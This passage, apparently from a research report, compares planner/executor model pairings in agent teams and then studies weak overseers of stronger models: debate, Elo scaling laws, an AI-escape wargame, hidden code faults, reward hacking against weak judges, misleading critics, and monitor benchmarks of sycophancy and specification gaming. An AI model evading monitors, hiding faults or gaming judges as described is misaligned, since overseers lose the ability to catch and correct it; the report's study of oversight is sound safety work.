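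At 6 to 1, the planner accounts for a seventh of the bill. If a stronger model costs four times as much in either role, upgrading the planner raises the bill by 43% and upgrading the executor raises it by 257%. The executor's upgrade has to bring six times the improvement to be equally good value. (The gap may be smaller at the prices given earlier. Anthropic charges the same for cached input on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and an executor rereads a great deal of cached text.)

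Using a cheaper executor sometimes didn't reduce accuracy. On the olympiad problems, Claude Opus 4.6 as both planner and executor got 80.2% right at $1.28 a problem. When Claude planned and Qwen3.5-27B, a self-hosted open model, executed, they got 80.6% right at $0.11 a problem.

### Pairs that help and pairs that hurt

Jiang and colleagues wanted to know whether a mixed team does better than the same money spent on two single-model teams. Write *a* for accuracy and *c* for cost per task, with the planner *p* first and the executor *q* second. Their synergy measure is

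$$\Delta = a_{pq} - \big[(1-w)\,a_{pp} + w\,a_{qq}\big], \qquad w = \frac{c_{pq}-c_{pp}}{c_{qq}-c_{pp}}$$

with *w* kept between 0 and 1. The largest value came from SWE-bench. GPT-5.4 in both roles solved 68.2% of the tasks and MiniMax-M2.7 in both roles solved 20.2%, but GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax solved 76.2%. For the mixed team's price, a company could have sent about a quarter of its tasks to the all-GPT team and the rest to the all-MiniMax team. It would then have solved 32.2% (0.25 × 68.2 + 0.75 × 20.2), so the synergy is +44 points.

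No company would choose that alternative, though, because the all-MiniMax team performs so poorly that almost anything beats spending most of the budget on it. When Jiang and colleagues compared the mixed team with the best single-model team available for the same money, the gain shrank to 8 points. That is still a good result, because the mixed team also cost less than the all-GPT team.

At the other extreme, Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 solved 32.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, while Claude in both roles solved 66.4% and GLM in both roles solved 68.0%, so the synergy is −36. Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that +44 and −36 come from one pair of models with the roles swapped, but in their results the two figures come from different pairs. Swapping the roles of GPT-5.4 and MiniMax lowers accuracy from 76.2% to 48.1%, with a synergy of −8.1.

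At least in these tests, how well a model planned depended on which model carried out the plan. Claude's plans worked well enough when Claude or MiniMax carried them out and badly when GPT-5.4 or GLM did. GLM reached 72.0% with plans from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. AgentCARD doesn't explain what was wrong with Claude's plans.

Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, found that a strong planner can hurt performance by failing to delegate. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst planner they tried because it often answered from memory instead of passing the question to the solver, which had the search tools. Opus in both roles scored 31.7%, while Ministral 3 8B, the cheapest planner, scored 74.3% with Opus as its solver. This probably isn't what happened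 on SWE-bench, because AgentCARD's instructions forbid the planner from doing the task itself.

An executor can also waste a plan. In the *TeamBench* experiments (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the executor could change files but couldn't read the full requirements, so it depended on what the planner told it. On average, the planners passed on 79% of the critical details, but only 24% appeared in the commands the executors ran and the output they got back. An executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words, so the true loss is smaller. Still, this is a rare measurement of Williamson's control loss, and it casts doubt on the premise that a hand-off depends mainly on who writes the instruction.

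The extreme synergies in AgentCARD are probably exaggerated. Jiang and colleagues give margins of error of 2 to 3 points for most scores, which looks too narrow. All 16 MedAgentBench scores for the commercial models are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks. The margin would then be about 8 points for scores near 90% and 12 points for scores near 70%. The SWE-bench scores with GLM as executor, including the one behind the −36 synergy, are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with as few as 25 tasks. The frequent wins by mixed teams are also weak evidence for mixing models, since 12 of the 16 commercial pairings are mixed. Somewhat more reassuringly, when Jiang and colleagues picked a team on half the tasks and tested it on the other half, the team they picked most often was the overall winner on four benchmarks and second on the fifth.

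### Dividing the credit for an upgrade

Suppose a developer replaces a weak model with a strong one in both roles and accuracy rises. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, credits each role with the average effect of its upgrade over the two possible orders of upgrading. Let *a* with the subscript *WS* be the accuracy with a weak planner and a strong executor, and so on. Then

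$$\phi_P = \tfrac12(a_{SW}-a_{WW}) + \tfrac12(a_{SS}-a_{WS}), \qquad \phi_E = \tfrac12(a_{WS}-a_{WW}) + \tfrac12(a_{SS}-a_{SW})$$

On FinanceBench, Jiang and colleagues used two sizes of one open model, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B. The small model in both roles got 28.7% right. Upgrading only the planner lowered this to 20.0%, upgrading only the executor raised it to 60.0%, and upgrading both gave 57.3%. So

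$$\phi_P = \tfrac12(20.0-28.7)+\tfrac12(57.3-60.0) = -5.7$$
$$\phi_E = \tfrac12(60.0-28.7)+\tfrac12(57.3-20.0) = +34.3$$

The two add up to the total gain of 28.6 points. A developer who paid for a better planner for this work would have made the team perform worse. The small planner with the large executor also beat every commercial pairing and cost less than a cent per question.

On MedAgentBench, the result for the same two models was the opposite, with a gain of 29.0 points from the planner and 3.0 from the executor. Upgrading only the planner took the team from 60% to 88%, and upgrading the executor as well added 4 points. Jiang and colleagues point out that each of these tasks depends on choosing the right operation in the records system, and that choice is made in the plan. Answering a finance question takes a long search through documents, during which the executor makes most of the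 decisions.

The table gives the results for all five benchmarks. Each open pair is a small and a large model from one family, and the commercial pair is MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1.

| Benchmark | Executor's cost as a multiple of planner's | Open models: planner / executor gain | Commercial models: planner / executor gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 2.1 | +29.0 / +3.0 | +11.7 / +5.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite (Qwen pair) | 4.3 | +20.0 / −0.5 | +25.3 / +22.6 |
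| FinanceBench | 6.2 | −5.7 / +34.3 | 0.0 / +6.0 |
| MCP-Atlas | 10.2 | −1.5 / +12.6 | +1.4 / +2.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 13.8 | −3.1 / +28.1 | 0.0 / +3.1 |

The planner's upgrade helped more on the two benchmarks where the executor's share of the cost was smallest. This makes sense if long execution both costs money and involves decisions, though five benchmarks are too few to establish a rule. It also makes a strong planner a less promising way to save money, because upgrading the planner is relatively cheapest on the tasks where it helped least.

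Jiang and colleagues say the more important role stays the same whichever models a developer upgrades. The signs of the differences mostly agree, but several of the differences for commercial models are too small to mean anything. The billing team's work is most like SWE-bench, where both commercial upgrades helped about equally. The planner is the better upgrade for that work because it costs about a quarter as much to run.

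Other tests more generally favour giving the planner the stronger model. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a weak planner hurt a team more than a weak executor did. *Who Plans, Who Edits?* (Dai and Mohammadi, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on repairing computer chip layouts. Its planner was closer to a full supervisor, because it got the work back whenever an edit failed to help. Strong planners with cheap executors succeeded in 26 of 34 runs, compared with 9 of 22 for cheap planners with strong executors.

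However, on the study's three main tasks, every strong or mid-priced model succeeded in every run when it worked alone. On the converter chip task, each successful repair cost $1.19 with Astra alone, $0.58 with Astra planning for the cheap GPT-5.6 Luna, and $0.28 with the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol alone. A mid-priced model alone was the cheapest reliable choice on all three tasks, so a developer should price that option before dividing the work. It isn't always enough, though. On four further repair tasks, Sol alone succeeded in 6 of 8 runs and Astra alone in 7.

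### A verifier that reads the plan

Jiang and colleagues also added a third role, a verifier that reads the plan before the executor starts. It checks whether the plan covers the whole request, names usable tools and puts the steps in a workable order. The verifier approves the plan unless it finds a specific defect, because models asked to criticise tend to find too many faults. If it finds a defect, the planner revises the plan, up to twice.

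On MCP-Atlas, AgentCARD kept MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor and tried GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 as planner and verifier. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly, with the cost per task in brackets.

| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 verifies | GPT-5.4 verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% ($0.043) | 83.8% ($0.039) |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% ($0.042) | 75.3% ($0.050) | 80.4% ($0.070) |

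GPT-5.4 was the better planner for this executor, but the best team used GLM as the planner and GPT-5.4 as the verifier. Checking a short plan costs less than writing one, so this team was also slightly cheaper than using GPT-5.4 as the planner without a verifier. Adding GLM as a verifier for GPT-5.4's plans increased the cost and lowered accuracy by 5 points, presumably because GLM's feedback led GPT-5.4 to change good plans.

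Jiang and colleagues derive from this the rule that a verifier is worth its cost only when it could plan better than the planner. The rule also fits their one FinanceBench test. Adding Qwen3.5-27B as verifier between a MiniMax planner and a GLM executor raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%, and Qwen had planned better than MiniMax when both worked with the same executor (57.3% against 48.0%). But the two-model Qwen team reached 60.0% for less than a fifth of the price. GLM also gained 4.6 points by checking its own plans, which the rule doesn't predict, although a difference that small could be chance.

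The rule is based on five teams and two benchmarks, and it concerns honest mistakes in plans. A verifier of this kind lowers *p*, the chance that a task goes badly, much as a better planner would. It doesn't check the executor's work, so it can't detect an executor that follows a sound plan but cheats on the tests. Jiang and colleagues also didn't measure how many bad plans the verifier approved.

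*TeamBench* tested a verifier that reads the executor's evidence after the work is done and gives the final verdict. Kim, Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three small commercial models to the three roles. When the verifiers gave a verdict on failing work, they approved it 49.4% of the time. This miss rate falls to 22.3% if every missing verdict counts as a refusal to approve. The false alarm rate stayed below 19%. Some verifiers approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished.

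In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, apparently in part because verifiers interfered with work that would have passed. Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest miss rate of the three models, at 77%, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The choice of verifier clearly matters, but a stronger model would have to do far better than these three to serve as the last check on a billing program.

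### Software that chooses the models

Testing every combination by hand soon becomes impractical, since four models in three roles already make 64 teams. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BAMAS*, automated the choice under a fixed budget. Their program uses integer programming, a method for finding the best whole-number choices under a constraint. It gives each model a weight and buys the set with the highest total weight that the budget allows. With two models, the weights are

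$$W_{\text{weak}} = 1, \qquad W_{\text{strong}} = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{B}{c_{\text{weak}}} \right\rfloor$$

If the budget *B* is $10 and a weak agent costs $1, the strong agent has a weight of 11, more than the combined weight of the ten weak agents the budget could buy. The program therefore always chooses a strong model when the budget covers one. This preference is an assumption built into the weights, so BAMAS can't provide evidence for it.

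A second stage learns which team structure to use. In structures with a planner or a critic, a fixed rule gives that role the strongest model. BAMAS never chose the planner-led structure on its three benchmarks, which Yang, Luo and colleagues attribute to its cost and to the damage a bad plan does. On short programming tasks, BAMAS solved 82.6% at 86% lower cost than MetaGPT, an elaborate simulated software company that solved 82.2%. Much of that saving comes from using a simpler team, since two DeepSeek-V3 agents in a chain solved 80.8% at 72% lower cost than MetaGPT.

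*ZEBRA* divides money between phases and leaves the models fixed. On 150 coding problems, with half of what the team would otherwise have spent, it kept 94.4% of the original quality, compared with 88.1% when a language model split the budget directly. It put about 60–66% of the money into reviewing and revising the code on medium and hard problems, but split the money almost evenly on HotpotQA. Working out the split took another 29% of total spending on the coding problems, which the budget didn't include. Dividing the money in proportion to what each phase normally spends did almost as well, so a company with good logs of that spending may not need *ZEBRA*'s extra step.

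Newer programs search over whole teams. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that found a substantial share of the best trade-offs between quality and cost for about 10% of the price of testing every team. *MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) chooses each agent's role and model while the team is working, according to how much money is left. It matched the accuracy of the strongest multi-agent systems and cost 82% less than the strongest competing program of this kind.

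Such percentages depend heavily on the comparison. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) tuned the instructions and the model for each role together. Their mixed team averaged 70.4 on five benchmarks and cost 85% less than a team that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout, which averaged 69.8. The simplest alternative, a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with tuned instructions, cost the same as the mixed team and scored 68.3, about 2 points lower.

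A developer who cares more about catching hidden faults than about getting correct answers could run the same kind of search, but plant known faults in the test tasks and score each team by how many it misses.

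## Oversight games: how the odds change with the capability gap

Researchers have tested weak overseers of strong models for several years, mostly in games where one side tries to mislead the other. The oldest is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Model judges got 48% right unaided, 54% after questioning a single model that argued for an assigned answer (a method called consultancy) and 76% after a debate. Human judges got 60%, 78% and 88%. But the judges' main handicap was that they hadn't read the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and consultant,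 with weaker models as judges, on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than alone, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than alone.

Later results are just as mixed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debate again helped when a text was hidden from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and models weaker than the debaters judge debates about little-known scientific developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy did not improve it. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Pooling several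 judges' votes, weighted by confidence, worked well for people but gave no significant gain for models.

### Ratings, odds and two plateaus

These studies each compared only a few judges, so they don't show how quickly the odds worsen as the gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 14 models against each other in four games, with each model playing both the overseer and the opponent the overseer had to stop.

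They scored the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the odds, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If the overseer has the rating $E_O$ and its opponent $E_W$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_W - E_O)/400}}$$

A model gets two of these ratings in each game, one for each role. To measure general capability, Engels and colleagues used a third rating, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This rating is a rough measure, since people may vote for a pleasant answer over a clever one.

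They expected the game rating *E* to depend on general capability *g* like this:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below *g*₁ a model can't play meaningfully, so its rating stays at a minimum. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂ its rating rises linearly with capability, with slope *m*. Above *g*₂ the model already plays as well as the game allows, so more capability doesn't raise its rating. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are at other things.

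Engels and colleagues tested for this curve in a counting game, where players take turns adding between one and four to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. Their ratings followed the curve, with a floor, a climb, and a ceiling once models had found the winning strategy.

If a monitor's performance improves with capability only between a floor and a ceiling, a developer can waste money on upgrades. Replacing a monitor that is below the floor with a slightly better model doesn't help unless the new model clears the floor. Once a model reaches the ceiling, a more expensive one does no better.

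### What a point of capability buys

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) criticises such findings for lacking a principled theory of allocation. The rating formula does imply a simple rule, however. On the straight part of both curves, write the overseer's rating as $a_O + m_O g_O$ and the opponent's as $a_W + m_W g_W$. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\,(E_O - E_W) = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\,\big(a_O - a_W + m_O\,g_O - m_W\,g_W\big)$$

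The effect of an extra point of general capability is proportional to the slope of the role that receives it. A point for the overseer adds about 0.0058 × $m_O$ to the log-odds, and a point for the opponent subtracts about 0.0058 × $m_W$.

In the simplest case, where the intercepts are equal and both slopes are 1, an overseer 400 points behind its opponent has odds of 1 to 10 and wins 9% of the time. At parity it wins 50%. The last column of the table shows how another 100 points would change the share of games the overseer loses, which stands in for the miss rate.

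| Overseer's lead | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | With 100 more points | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 9% | 91% | 85% | 7% |
| −200 | 24% | 76% | 64% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 36% | 28% |
| +200 | 76% | 24% | 15% | 37% |
| +400 | 91% | 9% | 5% | 41% |

The number of unnoticed bad outcomes is proportional to the miss rate, so budget decisions should use the last column. The same upgrade is worth about six times as much to an overseer that is well ahead as to one that is far behind. A small improvement to an outclassed monitor is therefore poor value, and the developer should either close most of the gap or spend the money on something else.

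An alternative to strengthening the monitor is to use weaker workers. With equal slopes, lowering the workers by 100 points improves the odds exactly as much as raising the monitor by 100, and it saves money, whereas a stronger monitor costs more. But weaker workers finish fewer tasks and make more honest mistakes.

The same algebra shows what a stronger worker costs in oversight. To keep the odds where they were, the monitor has to improve by

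$$\Delta g_O = \frac{m_W}{m_O}\,\Delta g_W$$

If the overseer's slope is 1.5 and the worker's is 1, workers that are 100 points stronger need a monitor that is 67 points stronger. If the slopes are 0.5 and 2, the monitor needs 400 more points, and there may be no such model on sale. (These slopes are invented.)

Suppose the workers and the monitor start at parity, with slopes of 1, and the company upgrades the workers by 100 points but leaves the monitor alone. The miss rate rises from 50% to 64%. The upgrade still reduces unnoticed bad outcomes if it makes bad outcomes overall at least 22% rarer. It might easily make honest errors that much rarer, but probably not misconduct.

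A developer also has to weigh each slope against the dollar cost of a rating point. According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), ten times as many attempts add exactly 400 points to a model's rating on a task if someone can pick out the best attempt. (If ten attempts compete against one, and all are equally good on average, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to be among the ten.) By that standard, 80 times the spending adds about 760 points, so Claude Fable 5.2 would have to beat Claude Haiku 5.5 by more than that to be better value than running Haiku 80 times. But a monitor usually can't tell which of its verdicts is best, so repetition will raise its rating much less.

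### The four games

In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who try to work out by discussion and voting which player is secretly against them. In debate, the judge is the overseer and both debaters count as opponents. In the code game, the opponent hides a fault in a program, and the overseer reads the program to decide whether anything is wrong with it. In the wargame, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays the company's monitor. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events and decides who won.

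| Game | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Opponent's rating as capability rises | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises less steeply | Overseer |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | Overseer |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | Overseer |
| Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | Opponent |

Making both sides stronger by the same amount helps the overseer in the first three games but helps the opponent in the code game. A company with a coding team would worry most about the last row.

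The details of the code game make that row less alarming. The opponent had to produce a working fault, one that let the program pass its ordinary tests but made it fail on one chosen input. Weak models often couldn't do this in five tries, so the overseer won by default. Stronger models succeeded more often, but overseers caught working faults at about the same rate whichever model wrote them. The slope is therefore steep because stronger models are better at producing working faults, and a worker that already writes working code may have little left to gain in this respect. We can't tell from these games whether stronger models have since learned to hide faults better.

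The overseer's nearly flat slope may be partly an artefact too. As Engels and colleagues describe the game, every program that reached the overseer contained a working fault, so an overseer that flagged everything would have won every time. The game therefore measures misses but not false alarms, and a weak model that flags programs readily could score as well as one that can tell faulty programs from sound ones.

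In debate, one debater argues for the truth, so a more persuasive model strengthens both sides of the argument. This nearly guarantees that the opponent's rating stays flat as the model improves, which is what makes debate attractive as a method. But on BoolQ, one of the four question sets, the judges' ratings were mostly flat too, so a more capable model doesn't always make a better judge.

### Chains of overseers

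If a weak model has little chance of overseeing a much stronger one, it might do better to oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The gap at each step is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, as with the hand-offs in Williamson's firm.

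With both slopes equal to 1, let *D* be the total gap in general capability and *A* the overseer's advantage, its lead in the game over an opponent of the same general capability. A chain of *n* equal steps then succeeds with probability

$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{\,(D/n \,-\, A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The table works this out for a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | No advantage | Advantage of 600 points |
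|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 65% |

If the game gives equally capable players even odds, adding steps only makes oversight less likely to succeed. However small the capability gap at each step, the overseer's chance of winning that step is still slightly below 50%, and oversight succeeds only if every step does. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case, and their calculations indicate the same wherever the opponent has the advantage. Extra steps help when the game favours the overseer, because narrowing the gap then makes success at each step nearly certain. Even then, beyond some number of steps, adding another creates more risk than it removes.

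With unequal slopes, the overseer's advantage changes along the chain. In Mafia, debate and the wargame, it grows as the models get stronger, so a wider gap calls for more steps. In the code game it shrinks, so two steps work best for a middle range of gaps and one step works best for smaller or larger gaps.

Engels and colleagues then estimated the best achievable chance of success at a gap of 400 points. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the wargame. These rates have different baselines, because a debate judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite debate as having the highest rate, but 51.7% is only about 12 rating points better than guessing. In a post on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*,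 Engels and colleagues add that once the gap passes about 1,000 points, the chance of success falls to roughly zero, except in debate, where it settles near 50%.

### How far to trust the numbers

The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the models in the study spanned only 274 Arena points, from 1103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (an early 2025 version of GPT-4o). In the code game, even the strongest opponents got past the weakest overseers barely half the time, far below the 90% estimated for a 400-point gap. That estimate depends on the fitted lines staying straight beyond the measured range and on neither side reaching a plateau.

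Engels and colleagues also had the models role-play misbehaviour, because they couldn't retrain the commercial ones to misbehave. A model that misbehaves on request may hide its conduct much less skilfully or persistently than one that learned to misbehave in training. The wargame is the furthest from real conduct, since the opponent only has to describe an escape that the narrator finds convincing. The narrator also had its own habits, such as giving the scientist whom the AI tries to manipulate the same name in 12% of the games.

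Estimates for chains also assume that the steps are independent. Dependence could raise or lower the chance of success. If the four links in the example above always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 91% of the time instead of 68%. It would do worse if a flaw that the first overseer judged harmless made the second one more lenient. It is also a leap to treat a model as trustworthy because it lost one game. The chain is a proposal for how a developer might come to trust a strong model before using it, and it offers little guidance on who should read a thousand transcripts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

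### Does general capability predict a good overseer?

The slope rule is useful only to the extent that general capability predicts skill in the role. Other games suggest that it predicts skill weakly, and that more capable models are sometimes worse overseers.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, cut Mafia down to a single exchange. A detective knows who the culprit is and says so, the culprit denies it, and a villager has to decide whom to believe. Over 14,000 games with ten models, a short formula predicted the results well:

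$$\ln\frac{P(\text{culprit wins})}{P(\text{culprit loses})} = v\,(m - d)$$

Here *m* is the culprit's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. Unlike the Elo formula, this one multiplies the skill gap by *v*. Doubling *v* from 1 to 2 cuts the culprit's chance from 27% to 12% if the detective is more convincing by one unit, but raises it from 73% to 88% if the culprit is more convincing by one unit. The worker, monitor and supervisor in a coding team have similar roles, so making the supervisor more responsive to the monitor's alarms helps only if the monitor makes a better case than the worker.

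The best villager was Grok 3 Mini, a cheap model, which identified the culprit 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more expensive model, did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. A developer who had picked the villager by general capability would have paid more for a less accurate one.

Two other studies of hidden-role games point the opposite way from Engels and colleagues' Mafia result. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) compared 18 models in *Among Us* and found that those trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards results, were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In *The Traitors*, GPT-4o deceived others better than weaker models did but was also unusually easy to deceive, though this is weak evidence because the test had only ten runs per model. The *Among Us* result deserves more weight because most of the models Engels and colleagues tested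 predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning, so the favourable slope in Mafia may not apply to today's models.

Instructions and effort can matter more than capability. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine monitors scored 30 to 49 points below the best possible score. The shortfall had no detectable relation to the monitors' capability, though with only nine models, only a strong relation would have been detectable. The same monitors scored almost perfectly once they were told what to compare. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), where a supervisor can step in while an agent works, the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied for first place with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those two also wrote the most reasoning at each check, six to nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol.

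The Elo formula still holds, because it uses each model's rating in its role, but those ratings can't be taken from a general leaderboard.

### When a stronger critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues studied what determines whether a weak judge benefits from debate. In their version, a strong model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of the model critiques the answer and may agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model gives the verdict. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

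Debate helped one pair of models and not another, though the gap in problem-solving ability was nearly the same in both. In the pair it helped, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the programming problems and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%. In the other, gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% and gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0%. Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked the critic's claims or just summarised them. Five pairs are too few to establish this, as Elasky and colleagues say, but both conditions are easy to test before deployment.

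When debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. This favours paying for one critique from a strong model and using a cheap one as the judge.

Very weak judges may do better when the strong models work through their disagreement together instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared the two methods. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with collaboration than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

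### Opponents that learn

In all these games the players' abilities stay fixed. Training changes them, because a worker rewarded by a weak judge learns what that judge will accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the model's own solution, the model's rewards, and so in effect its Elo rating against that judge, kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

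Training a critic alongside it to find fault largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and it stayed near the peak instead of dropping. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. Adding a round of rebuttal brought no advantage with the normal judge, but it made up for most of the loss when the researchers weakened the judge further. At least in maths, a developer can therefore use argument between strong models in place of a stronger judge, but this requires extra training and extra text.

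The critic can also turn into the judge's opponent. Without a word limit, it learned to win nearly every time by exploiting the judge's weakness for long answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training produces this behaviour unless the developer restricts the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which produced more correct answers but also a critic that misled the judge. So the odds a developer measures before training may not hold afterwards, and if a monitor's verdicts feed into the workers' rewards, the developer needs to test the monitor again against the trained workers.

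## Weak and strong monitors reading the same transcripts

Most monitors only read a transcript and decide whether to flag it, so a developer can compare a weak monitor with a strong one by giving both the same transcripts. Yang and colleagues built AutoMonitor-Bench for this purpose. It pairs each bad response with a harmless one to the same request, so a monitor can't succeed by learning which requests look dangerous. Of its 3,010 samples, 1,172 involve safety and permission violations, such as insecure code; 962 involve sycophancy and bias, where a misleading hint sways the model; and 876 involve specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole to look successful.

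The 22 monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the bad cases. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed few, and most of the open models missed many. But models that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation across models was −0.54), so part of this range reflects how readily a model flags transcripts rather than how well it tells good ones from bad. Larger models weren't reliably better either. Llama 3.1 raised a great many false alarms in both its 8-billion and its 70-billion-parameter versions.

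The same model's miss rate can also vary widely. Yang and colleagues gave four monitors two sets of instructions. One asked only for a verdict, and the other also asked for supporting quotations.

| Monitor | Verdict only: misses / false alarms | With quotations: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% |
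| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% |

Gemini's miss rate halved when it had to quote evidence, but the sum of its miss rate and false alarm rate rose from 51% to 65%. A monitor that flags cases at random, without reading them, has a sum of 100%, so Gemini was flagging more cases but had become worse at telling which ones to flag. Yang and colleagues conclude that instructions mostly trade one kind of error for the other. That is true of three of these monitors, but Qwen3-14B improved on both.

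Two monitors can therefore be compared fairly only if they have the same false alarm rate or if one has both a higher detection rate and a lower false alarm rate. GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast did well by that standard, while many of the others were worse on both rates than at least one other monitor.

### Training a weak monitor

A developer can train a weak monitor on examples of misconduct instead of using a stronger one. Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, using up to 153,581 examples. Training on insecure code cut the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on all the data, which didn't include specification gaming, raised the miss rate for specification gaming from 49% to 70%.

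They read this as a failure to generalise. The results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, suggest a slightly different explanation, which is that the model had almost no ability to spot gaming to begin with and training on insecure code taught it to flag less. Before training, it missed 43% of the specification gaming in code and flagged 47% of the harmless cases, which is barely better than guessing. After training, it missed 90% and flagged 1%, so the sum of the two error rates hardly changed. Training on harmful answers to ordinary questions did carry over, since misses on gaming stayed about the same, at 44%, while false alarms fell to 19%.

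A small trained monitor may be all a company needs to catch a fault it can describe and collect examples of. The monitor would be a poor last check for any other fault, and people could easily mistake a lack of warnings for evidence that no other faults exist.

### Twenty bad transcripts in ten thousand

Half of the cases in AutoMonitor-Bench contain misconduct. Misconduct should be much rarer in real work, which changes what a developer gains from a better monitor. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and two monitors with invented error rates read them all.

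| | Weak monitor | Strong monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40% | 15% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Bad transcripts caught | 12 | 17 |
| False alarms | 998 | 499 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.2% | 3.3% |

With miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the odds that an alarm is real are

$$\frac{\text{bad transcripts}}{\text{harmless transcripts}} \times \frac{1-m}{f}$$

The last fraction is 6 for the weak monitor and 17 for the strong one. Most of the improvement comes from halving the false alarms, which doubles the fraction. Cutting the misses from 40% to 15% multiplies it by only 1.4.

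If engineers can investigate every alarm, the strong monitor finds five more bad transcripts than the weak one. If they have time for only 100 alarms, chosen at random, they will find on average about 1 of the 20 bad transcripts with the weak monitor and about 3 with the strong one, which gives effective miss rates of 94% and 84%. A monitor that can put the most suspicious transcripts first would do better.

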